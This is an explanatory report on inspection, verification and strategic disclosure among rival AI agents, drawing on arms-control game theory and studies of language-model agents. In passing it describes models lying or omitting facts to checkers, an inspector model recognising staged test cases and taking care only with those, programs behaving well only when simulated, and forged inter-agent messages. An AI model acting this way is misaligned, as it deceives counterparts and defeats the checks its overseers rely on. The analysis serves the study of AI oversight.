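Testing and attestation give evidence about what an agent's program will do, and an inspector can look for what the agent is already doing. Suppose a block booking takes an hour to go through, and the van platform has an inspector that searches for bookings in progress. If the inspector reports one within the hour, the other agent can still block-book, and the two split the pool. Such an inspector can deter an agent from escalating in secret and reassure the other agent that nothing is under way, but it may be reliable enough for only one of these purposes.

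### Deterring a secret attack

Let q be the probability that the inspector reports an escalation in time for the other side to answer in kind. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival pays c for certain but gains μ only if no report arrives in time, so it can expect (1 − q)μ − c. Refraining yields 0, so the agent has no reason to attack once

q ≥ 1 − c/μ.

For a hawk with c = 1 and μ = 4, the detection threshold is 75%. It falls to 25% at c = 3 and is close to 100% for a hawk that loses almost nothing by attacking. If μ is 4 for everyone, 75% detection cuts the share of dominant hawks from 40% to 10%. A penalty lowers the threshold. If the hawk with c = 1 also forfeits a deposit of 4 whenever a timely report exposes it, 37.5% detection is enough.

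Without a penalty, deterrence depends on the victim's response. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify international AI agreements, leaves open what response would deter violations. In the conflict game, most victims have good reason to respond, because responding reduces their loss from d to c. A dominant dove would rather suffer the attack than respond, so even perfect detection doesn't protect it.

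Timely reports also make agents less afraid, since an agent that refrains now loses 15 only to attacks that the inspector misses. It escalates first only if

p > [c − (1 − q)μ] / [(1 − q)(d − μ) + qc].

In the standard example, this has a large effect on the fear spiral.

| Chance of timely detection | Belief threshold at c = 5 | Agents escalating when the spiral stops | Chance that both refrain |
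|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 45% | 8% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| 75% | 67% | 0.4% | 99% |

Once detection exceeds about 39%, the spiral no longer reaches everyone. Mutual escalation is still an equilibrium, as it is without an inspector.

These figures assume that the inspector never raises a false alarm and never stops inspecting. The second assumption fails if the agents do the inspecting and it lowers their own payoffs. Suppose an inspection lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and always detects an attack, and an agent with c = 5 avoids a loss of 10 by learning of an attack in time. If its rival never attacked, the agent would stop inspecting, and a hawk would then start attacking. In equilibrium, the hawk attacks 5% of the time, just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile. A larger penalty reduces how often the agent inspects but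 not how often the hawk attacks. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this result, known as the paradox of penalties, and cites laboratory experiments in which offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. An outside inspector that commits to a fixed rate of inspection avoids the problem.

### Reassurance and false alarms

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) defines an inspector's two possible errors as raising an alarm when the other side has acted legally and raising no alarm when it has acted illegally. How reassuring verification is depends on how often each error occurs.

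Suppose an agent with c = 5 puts the chance that its rival will escalate at 40%, which is above its threshold of 33%. The inspector misses 30% of rivals that will escalate and wrongly accuses 10% of peaceful ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 escalate, and the inspector reports 28 of them and misses 12. It clears 54 of the 60 peaceful rivals and wrongly accuses 6. After a clean report, the chance of escalation is therefore 12 in 66, or about 18%, and the agent refrains. After an alarm, it is 28 in 34, or about 82%, and the agent escalates.

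In this example, the false alarms do no extra harm, because without an inspector the agent would have escalated against all 100 rivals. But if its initial estimate were 20%, it would refrain without an inspector. With one, it would attack the 8 of 80 peaceful rivals that the inspector wrongly accuses, so false alarms would start conflicts that would not otherwise have happened. The agent would still benefit from the inspections, which would cut its expected loss from 3 to about 2, but the mistakes would harm its peaceful rivals.

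The effect of an alarm is also hard to reverse. If the agent starts at 40% and receives an alarm, one clean report from an independent inspection of the same quality lowers its estimate only to 61%. Another lowers it to 34%, still just above the threshold, so it takes a third clean report to bring the estimate below it.

Some agents should ignore the inspector. An agent with c = 5 that starts below about 6.5% refrains even after an alarm, and one that starts above about 60% escalates even after a clean report. Easily frightened agents need a better inspector. At c = 1, the threshold is 6%, so an agent that starts at 40% still escalates after a clean report. To reassure it with one report, the inspector would have to catch at least 91% of violations. Three clean reports would also reassure it, but only if their errors were independent. An inspector that searches the same accounts each time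 will keep missing the same hidden account.

A detection rate means little by itself. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991) points out that an inspector that always declares a violation never misses one. O'Neill also criticises assuming that the initial belief about whether a rival is cheating stays fixed, since a rival that knows about a better inspector will cheat less. In his example, one test catches 30% of violations with a 20% false-alarm rate, and a better one catches 76% with a 10% rate. Switching to the better test cuts cheating from 53% to 12%. Because so few rivals still cheat, the chance that an alarm indicates guilt falls from 63% to 50%, but the inspecting side is much better off.

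The same thing can happen to the booking agents. Suppose the inspector in the earlier example deters most attackers, so the share that escalate falls from 40% to 5%. An alarm then means only a 27% chance of attack, and an agent with c = 5 should ignore it. But if agents ignore alarms, the inspector no longer deters anyone. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% solves this, because an alarm then means a 79% chance of attack, which is high enough for the agent to respond.

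*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for cyberattacks, where a defender faces several possible attackers and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks can weaken it if the defender can't tell who was responsible, because the added risk of retaliating against the wrong party makes the defender more reluctant to act. In 1998, for example, American investigators initially attributed a series of intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the hackers were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. When there are only two booking agents, each knows whom to blame, but in a pool with 50 retailers, a report that vans are disappearing might do more harm than good unless it identifies the account.

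### Detection in time

An inspector's speed matters as much as its accuracy, because a report that arrives too late deters nobody. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, bases its standards for timely detection on how long a state would need to turn its material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

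Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this idea to a pause in the development of advanced AI by two rival countries. The follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes development, the leader has until the follower catches up to find out and restart its own programme. Gan calls this the response window, w. Findings arrive at random at a rate of m per month, so the probability of detection within the window is

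1 − exp(−mw).

Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. Breaking out therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival finds out in time and both race, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter it. This is the same condition as 1 − c/μ in the conflict game. At the start of the pause, the rival has 12 months to detect a breakout, so monitoring that produces one finding every 31 months on average is enough to reach 32%.

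A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter a country from breaking out, but one that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for this, because at Gan's prices it would cost each of them 6.7, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The most monitoring they would pay for gives a 49% chance of detection at the start.

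The window also shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Shorter windows need more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
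| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan presents these numbers as illustrations and says there is no evidence for choosing two of the main values behind the payoffs. The date also depends on the assumption that being overtaken, even temporarily, is decisive. In Gan's simulation, though, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish first. Racing by both sides remains an equilibrium throughout. All findings in the model are true, so it leaves out the conflicts that false alarms cause.

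Gan shows that deterrence can fail when the threatened response is not believable. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower win than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

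### Which claims do language models check?

An agent that checks its rival's statements also has to decide which ones to check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this choice with a game called MixTalk. One language model, the sender, knows the 12 or 24 facts that make up a job application, an insurance claim or a used-car listing. It writes a message that may state, distort or omit any of them. Only half of the facts can be checked, and another model, the receiver, can make only two to eight checks before estimating them all. The receiver's score rises with the accuracy of its estimates and falls with each check it makes. The sender scores more when some of the estimates are inflated, but loses points if a check exposes a false claim.

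Five models played both roles in 30 versions of the game. These are the average results with 12 facts.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks | Payoff as receiver | True claims disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 12% |
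| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 5% |

The last column weights facts by their importance and gives true claims that the receiver rejected as a share of all the facts.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. This fits Kimi and Gemini, but GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and with only five models the pattern is weak. The evidence is clearer that the receivers were all about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checks. The best receiver, GPT-5 mini, also disbelieved true claims most often. In MixTalk, such a mistake only lowers accuracy somewhat, but a booking agent that wrongly disbelieved a promise of restraint might start a conflict.

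The researchers then changed how much the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. With no checks and no charge for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, lies almost disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable facts. A booking agent could describe one of its accounts truthfully and checkably and never mention the other. An inspection agreement therefore has to specify what each side must report and how the other side can check it.

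Receivers can learn to check more efficiently. Mahmud and colleagues worked out which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent, then put advice based on these findings into Grok's prompt. With 24 facts, Grok's spending on checks fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%. With 12 facts, its payoff rose by less than 1%. But the researchers reused the senders' original messages, so no sender could adapt. A sender that knew which claims Grok now tended to skip could lie in those claims.

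Random checks are harder to exploit. In Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, at most about 1% of approved deals broke the rules, whether the risk manager checked all four claims or just one chosen at random. This doesn't show that single checks deter lying, because the trader was mostly honest even without checks. None of the single checks failed, but 26% of the full audits did.

Agents may also make false statements because they fail to check the facts. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), trading agents used tools for checking records in routine work, but not enough before making claims to others. When agents did check before making a false claim about a past transfer, they often looked at current stock, which couldn't confirm or refute the claim. A fixed rule about which record to consult before each kind of claim might help, though the researchers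 haven't tested one.

### From months to seconds

Gan's formula for detection also applies to software agents, but their windows are much shorter. For a 75% chance of detection, the average time to a finding must be no more than 72% of the window. That is 43 minutes if a block booking takes an hour, and 0.72 seconds if it takes one second.

The response has to fit into the same window as detection. If the inspector achieves 75% detection over an hour but the retailer's manager needs 50 minutes to approve a response, only reports from the first ten minutes are useful, and effective detection falls to about 21%. An automatic response avoids this delay but removes the chance for a person to notice a false alarm. Even rare errors add up when agents act fast. An inspector that makes 1,000 independent checks of honest agents a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, has a 63%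 chance of raising at least one false alarm on any given day.

A reversible response reduces this danger. After an alarm, the platform could hold enough vans for the other retailer and release them if a more thorough check found nothing. The second check would have to be much more reliable than the first, because a clean result from an equally reliable check wouldn't outweigh the alarm.

Software platforms, unlike states, can also lengthen the window by rule. The van platform could delay every block booking by a day and notify the other retailer immediately. Detection would be close to certain because the platform handles all the bookings itself. However, retailers with an urgent and innocent need for a season's vans would have to wait. The rule would also do nothing about attacks outside the platform, such as a private deal with a van owner.

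### Who could inspect?

The platform is the obvious inspector for the booking agents, because it already has the records. *Colosseum* (2026) simulated a similar authority among agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, some of which spread false claims about when another agent was available. When all the agents could see an unalterable record of that agent's true availability, the false claim went from succeeding in 8 of 40 cases to none. Some agents kept sending misleading messages, but the others didn't believe them. The record in this test was always correct, and every agent saw it without having to ask.

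However, a platform that earns more from block bookings has a reason to overlook them. An outside inspector that charges a fee may save money by not looking, and one that works for a single retailer may raise alarms that suit its client. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by the economist David Rahman that occasional planted violations can keep a monitor honest, even if monitoring is costly and only the monitor knows what it has seen. The two retailers could agree to have a third party make occasional fake block bookings and dock the inspector's pay for any it failed to report.

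Planted cases would also measure the inspector's error rates, which the retailers need in order to interpret its reports. O'Neill notes that experts who distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes can estimate such rates from records of both. Few states have broken an arms agreement often enough to provide similar data, but a platform could stage thousands of block bookings and honest bookings overnight. The staged cases would have to look exactly like real ones, because an inspector that is a language model might otherwise recognise them and take care only with those.

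Both retailers also have to trust the inspector with their records. The inspector can limit what they reveal to each other by publishing only its verdict, which matters because disclosure can itself make an attack more likely.

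## When does revealing more make escalation more likely?

Even an inspector that never makes a mistake can start a conflict if its report gives the other side a reason to attack. Baliga and Sjöström model this as a four-stage game between a large power, A, and a small country, B, that may be developing weapons of mass destruction.

1. B chooses how much to invest in a weapons programme, and A sees the amount. More investment makes success more likely.
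2. B learns whether the programme has succeeded. A doesn't.
3. B may prove the truth to A, either by showing its weapons or by letting inspectors confirm that it has none. It can't fake either proof.
4. A decides whether to attack.

A is one of two types, and B doesn't know which. If A is fearful, it would like peace but attacks if B seems too likely to be armed. If A is greedy, it wants what B owns and attacks if B seems likely enough to be defenceless.

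### Deterrence by doubt

Suppose A assigns probability σ to booking agent B having a standby contract that lets it block-book at a moment's notice. A fearful A loses 5 by block-booking first, and 10 by holding back if B has the contract. It holds back if 10σ is less than 5, so its cutoff, x<sub>f</sub>, is 50%. A greedy A gains 4 by block-booking if B doesn't have the contract and loses 6 if B does. It block-books if 4(1 − σ) is greater than 6σ, so its cutoff, x<sub>g</sub>, is 40%.

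If σ is at least 40% but below 50%, neither type of A attacks. B can achieve this by investing just enough to bring σ to 40% and then not proving whether there is a contract. It has no reason to offer proof later, because proof of a contract would lead a fearful A to attack, and proof that there is none would lead a greedy A to attack.

This works only if x<sub>g</sub> is below x<sub>f</sub>. If the greedy type's gain rises from 4 to 9, its cutoff rises to 60%, and at least one type then attacks at every value of σ. Baliga and Sjöström note that ambiguity may still be B's best policy, but it can't rule out an attack. B's cost of investing must also be low enough, and B must not want the weapons too much for their own sake.

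Suppose the platform now forces B to reveal whether it has a contract, and B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is greedy. If B keeps σ at 40%, the chance of an attack rises from zero to 54%. B can cut this to 30% by making sure it has a contract, so compulsory inspection encourages B to arm. A fearful A also does worse, because it now attacks an armed B and loses 5, whereas under ambiguity it expected to lose 4.

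*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) finds that ambiguity reduces a small country's incentive to invest in weapons, but that the missing information can lead to harmful mistakes. In the model, ambiguity also doesn't always protect the small country from attack.

B can face the same dilemma even if it knows each rival's motives. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to pre-empt if it is strong. Whether silence is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. A retailer in a large van pool could easily have rivals of both kinds.

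### When silence gives the answer away

Withholding information often fails to keep others uncertain. If sellers in Akerlof's car market could prove how good their cars were, owners of good cars would do so, and buyers would offer less for the rest. Owners of middling cars would then prove theirs too, and buyers would conclude that any car without proof was worthless. Economists call this unraveling, and where it happens, the possibility of proof is enough to reveal all the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the result to work by Milgrom and Grossman in 1981.

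The same thing happens in the inspection model if B knows A's type. If A is fearful, an unarmed B would invite inspectors in, so A would take silence to mean that B was armed. If A is greedy, an armed B would show its weapons, so A would take silence to mean that B was unarmed.

Unraveling requires the sender to know which facts the receiver will welcome. Every buyer prefers a good car, but fearful and greedy rivals welcome opposite facts about B. If B doesn't know which kind of rival A is, it can't tell which facts A would welcome, so A can't treat B's silence as bad news. Unraveling can also fail if proof takes substantial resources, or if the receiver doesn't know whether the sender can provide it. For AI agents, a bigger obstacle may be that the evidence for a harmless fact often reveals a dangerous one as well.

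### Proof of compliance that exposes a weakness

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring a state to check its compliance can also make it easier to attack. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

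In the conflict game, the two requirements can clash. Suppose μ is 4 and B is a hawk with c = 1, who would be tempted to attack secretly unless A had at least a 75% chance of detecting the attack in time. B opens its records to provide that chance, but the records also show A where B is vulnerable. This adds 2 to A's gain from a surprise attack at full openness and proportionately less at lower levels. If A has c = 5, it stays peaceful towards a restrained B only while its gain is no more than 5, which limits the chance of detection to 50%. No level of openness then meets both requirements. If the records added only 1 to A's gain, any level from 75% upwards would work.

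Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing useful for an attack, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither side would be militarily worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain why agreements are rare. Something must also make states refuse the monitoring.

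Governments negotiating past arms limits worried that inspections would reveal too much. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, whose limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped the idea of allowing inspections at any time and place from their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The American solution included a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

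Iraq is harder to interpret, because Saddam Hussein resisted inspections even after he had given up his weapons. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that he may have wanted to deter attackers by leaving them unsure whether he was armed. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself from a coup. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. The recordings are more direct evidence than any offered for the deterrence explanation, though he could have had both motives.

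The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important disputes, but it may not have caused all of that spending, since the states also had other reasons to arm.

An AI agent that shares its code to prove it will refrain from escalating tonight may also reveal the highest price its retailer would pay for a van. Sharing a network's weights can be worse, because a rival with a copy can privately test thousands of offers on it and use whichever gets the best terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent that shares its source code may give away private information before learning anything in return.

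### Disclosure with a condition attached

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even AGIs, despite their greater capability, might not avoid conflicts that are costly by their own standards. As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other side has committed to using it in an agreed way.

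Suppose the two retailers are dividing 100 vans, and A makes a single offer. If B rejects it, both block-book, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 vans. B then ends up with 60 vans if it is well funded and 20 if it isn't, and A gets the rest. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is well funded. B's accounts would show whether it is, but they would also show which of two depots B has left unsecured. A would gain 5 by raiding the unsecured depot and lose 10 by raiding the other, so it would raid only if it knew which was unsecured.

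A well-funded B would get 50 from a conflict and a poorly funded one 10. A's best offer is 10, because keeping 90 vans four times out of five outweighs the occasional conflict. A well-funded B could avoid the conflict by opening its accounts, and A would then offer it, say, 51. But A would also raid the depot, and B would lose 15.

| What a well-funded B does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, so both block-book | 30 | 50 |
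| Opens its accounts unconditionally | 54 | 36 |
| Opens them only to an A that has committed to a 40–60 split and no raid | 40 | 60 |

B therefore stays silent unless it can attach a condition. With the condition, both sides do better than in a conflict. If a poorly funded B still gets 10, A's average rises from 78 to 80. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure comes from an example by DiGiovanni and Clifton. In it, two countries are on the verge of war, and inspectors who assess one country's strength would also discover its weak point.

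In their formal version, each player submits a commitment device that reads the other players' devices, chooses an action, and determines which players will learn its own player's private information. If all the devices are the agreed ones, they disclose everything to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose nothing to that player and punish it. Like CliqueBot, the devices avoid an endless regress by checking which devices they face instead of predicting what those devices will do.

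DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result that describes every outcome an arrangement can sustain. An outcome can be sustained if and only if the players can produce it by some joint plan and every type of player gets at least what it could expect if the others tried to minimize its payoff while keeping their private information hidden from it. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, where no player could do better without another doing worse.

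The theorem assumes that players can prove their private facts, that they start with the same probabilities for each other's types, and that all the devices can see the same random signal. Without proof, a poorly funded B would claim to be well funded and collect 60 vans instead of 10. An earlier theorem by Forges covers devices that can't prove anything, but only for outcomes that give nobody a reason to lie about their type.

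Agents could do this with programs that don't need to match exactly. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a program by Oesterheld that simulates the other agents' programs. Their version checks whether the others would disclose their facts and carry out their part of the plan, and cooperates if they would do both. With a small probability ε, it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks. A shared stream of random numbers makes all copies do so together, which ends the chain of simulations.

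The program can't distinguish a simulation from the real run, so it can't be written to behave well only when simulated. The shortcuts make some exploitation possible, but at ε = 1% no program can gain more than about 2% of the game's largest payoff from it.

No current AI system has the transparency and commitment abilities that the theorem requires, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge. Agents from different developers might not be able to understand each other's devices. They would also have to agree on a plan, because a split of 45 to 55 would also suit both retailers better than a conflict, and devices that required different splits would punish each other.

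### Releasing only one answer

In the van example, A sees all of B's accounts and B relies on A's commitment not to raid. Under a safer arrangement, A would learn only that B is well funded, which is all A needs to know for the bargain, without learning anything about the depots.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code, work out what the devices would do and disclose, and report only that. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything a device would not disclose. Each side would still need assurance that the other had put in a genuine copy. A simpler option would be to keep an agent's private data separate from the code that governs its strategy, so that the agent could show the code without the data.

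An inspector that publishes only its verdict could do the same job. Coe and Vaynman note that this would in principle remove the trade-off they describe, but only if both sides trusted the inspector, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets.

Releasing only one answer doesn't help if that answer is itself dangerous. Confirming that B has a standby contract is enough to provoke a fearful A. To reveal it safely, B needs A to commit beforehand not to attack, whatever the answer is. A greedy A that expects B to be defenceless would give up a profitable attack by agreeing, so it may demand some vans in exchange.

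### Knowing how close a rival is

Information about capabilities can also make agents more reckless even when it doesn't prompt an attack. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to deploy a powerful new technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and if its safety level is 70%, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing.

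Learning about a rival's capability can make states less careful if they discover that they are close, because each can then win by cutting a few more corners. It can make them more careful if they discover that they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be cautious. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

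Suppose a state values winning safely at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 0.1, and that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If both states' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 100%. A gap of 0.45 means a 50% risk of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 means 90%. If each state knows only its own capability, it can't tell whether the race is close, and a capable state chooses a fairly high level of safety because it will probably win anyway. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 3, the average risk is about 13% when they are private and 27% when they are public.

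Public information is safer in less decisive races, because cutting corners does less to secure a win and states that can see each other's capabilities respond more strongly to this. In an illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues that uses a narrower range of capabilities, public information stops being safer once a performance lead of 0.1 wins more than about 65% of the time. States that don't know their own capability never run a greater risk than those that do, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would benefit them.

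The paper's historical examples fit both effects. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its own programme. Around the same time, Soviet leaders boasted about long-range missiles without proving they had them. The Americans believed they were behind and built quickly, but by 1961 they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the real numbers might have slowed the Americans down. But the paper has only one example for each combination of gap and secrecy, so these cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

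### Knowing one's own stakes

More information is less dangerous when it concerns an agent's own interests and stays private. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) study a confrontation that continues until one side gives in or a disaster ends it. The side that gives in gets a payoff of 1, the other gets 1 plus the value of winning to it, and both get 0 if there is a disaster. Neither side knows when the disaster will come, and each can only estimate how much it values winning.

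If both sides' estimates of what winning is worth become more accurate without rising on average, peace becomes more likely and both sides do better on average. Suppose winning is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each side. If neither side knows more than that, both act as if winning were worth 5, and they avoid disaster 28.6% of the time. If each learns its own value, they avoid it 53.3% of the time. Learning the value makes a side with little to gain give in sooner and a side with a lot to gain hold out longer. The first effect matters more because a single concession ends the confrontation.

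This result doesn't conflict with the dangers of disclosure, because neither side learns anything about the other. It also depends on the two values being independent. It would apply if two retailers each worked out privately what a season's vans would be worth to them, but not if a forecast of van prices affected both values.

Giving only one side better information can make escalation more likely. If both sides start out equally informed, slightly improving one side's information helps, but at first only half as much as improving both. If one side starts out better informed, even a small improvement for one side can make peace less likely. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, each side's value of winning lies between 0 and 1. One side knows its own value, while the other knows little more than the average. They avoid disaster more than 99.99% of the time because the poorly informed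 side gives in almost at once to most opponents. If that side also learns its exact value, it has reason to hold out when the value is high, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 87%.

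## How can others use these channels to deceive, provoke or collude?

So far, the messages and evidence have come from the two agents or from an inspector with no reason to want a conflict. But a third party may profit from a conflict. Suppose a broker earns a commission whenever retailer A block-books. The broker keeps A's accounts, so it knows how much escalating would cost A. It has no power over either booking agent, but both read its public posts.

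In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) add such a player, which they call a hawkish extremist, to the conflict game. The extremist always wants A to escalate and would rather B didn't. They prove that the extremist can make both sides more aggressive through cheap talk, even though everyone knows what it wants.

Their examples include the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament. They write that Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored the militants who carried it out. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops to the Indian border. He had earlier sent those troops to the Afghan border while trying to suppress militant groups.

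### How a provocation works

In the standard example, everyone escalates anyway, so there is no peace for a provocateur to break. Suppose instead that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, with μ = 0.1 and d = 15 as before, so that a quarter of agents are dominant doves. Without the broker, the fear spiral stops at a cost of 0.39, so only 2% of agents escalate and both sides refrain 96% of the time.

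The broker posts an inflammatory message only if it will make A switch from restraint to escalation. If A's cost is very low, A will escalate without any encouragement, and if it is very high, A will refrain whatever happens. In both cases, a post would only stir up B. B can therefore infer from a post that A is about to escalate, and its best response is to escalate too unless it is a dominant dove. That makes the chance of escalation by B 75%. A can work this out, so it escalates if its cost is below

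Γ(15) = 0.1 + 14.9 × 0.75 = 11.275.

Silence is informative too. The broker would have posted if A had been one of the agents that a post can tip into escalating. If it says nothing, A's cost must be either below some cutoff y, where A escalates anyway, or above 11.275. The second range is 8.725 wide, so B puts the chance of escalation by A at y/(y + 8.725). With x as B's own cutoff, the two best responses are

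y = 0.1 + 14.9 × x/20

x = 0.1 + 14.9 × y/(y + 8.725),

which gives y ≈ 3.05 and x ≈ 3.96.

| | No broker | Broker posts | Broker stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A escalates if its cost is below | 0.39 | 11.28 | 3.05 |
| B escalates if its cost is below | 0.39 | 15 | 3.96 |
| Chance that A escalates | 2% | 100% | 26% |
| Chance that B escalates | 2% | 75% | 20% |
| Chance that both refrain | 96% | 0% | 59% |

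The broker posts 41% of the time, and its presence cuts the overall chance of peace from 96% to 35%. An A with c = 5 loses 4.98 on average with the broker, compared with 0.29 without it. Even the most hawkish agents are worse off, because they also want their rivals to refrain.

### Why the agents can't just ignore it

Neither agent can safely ignore a post that the other will act on. If B has c = 5 and is the only one to ignore the post, B loses 15 instead of 5. If A has c = 5 and is the only one to ignore it, A loses 11.25 on average instead of 4.98.

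Both agents could ignore the broker from the start, which is also an equilibrium. But once they are in the habit of reacting, they will find it hard to agree on restraint after a post. Peace would be possible, since the post reveals that A is a coordination type. But A may fear that B is a dominant hawk trying to trick it, and an appeal for calm is open to Aumann's objection to cheap talk. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may look weak. If B's owner gives it a reward of more than d − μ (14.9 in this example) for retaliating, B may escalate after a post even if it expects A to refrain. Under some further conditions on costs, there is then no equilibrium in which the agents ignore the broker.

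A peacemaker can't undo the damage by posting calming messages, because it would post them whatever A's cost was, so in theory they carry no information. (In games like chicken, a peacemaker's message can make A back down and embolden B, while a provocateur's has no effect.) A second provocateur, working for B's side, lowers the chance of peace in this example from 35% to 25%. With other numbers, adding this provocateur could raise the chance of peace, because its silence reveals something about B.

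*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) tested the model on people in a laboratory. The third parties didn't use their private information as the theory predicts, so their messages revealed nothing about costs. Players still escalated more after a hawkish message and less after a dovish one, and the sender's interests made little difference to how they responded. They escalated 36% of the time without a third party, 34% with a provocateur and 19% with a peacemaker. Messages seem to have worked by suggestion, giving both players the same idea of what the other would do. If language models react in the same way, a provocateur would not need inside knowledge, but a trusted peacemaker could do more good than the theory predicts.

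In the model, the broker's posts work only if they are public, because A reacts only to what it expects B to do after reading them. A platform could therefore keep third parties off the channel that both agents read. The agents could also leave the decision to programs like DupocBot, which respond to each other's code rather than to the news.

### Forged messages and hijacked agents

An impostor can start a conflict without any of this reasoning, for example by writing to A in B's name to announce a block booking at midnight. In the standard example, an agent with c = 5 escalates unless it thinks there is at least a 67% chance that the message is forged, even if B is peaceful whenever the message is forged.

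*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic proof of origin. Agents often identify one another from the conversation and role descriptions, which an attacker can fake.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some agents' reports are corrupted. For each of seven models, groups of two, three or five copies played a repeated stag hunt. Players who chose the stag each received a payoff of 4 if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise, while those who chose hares always received 2. The agents chose in turn, and each publicly reported its choice with a one-sentence reason.

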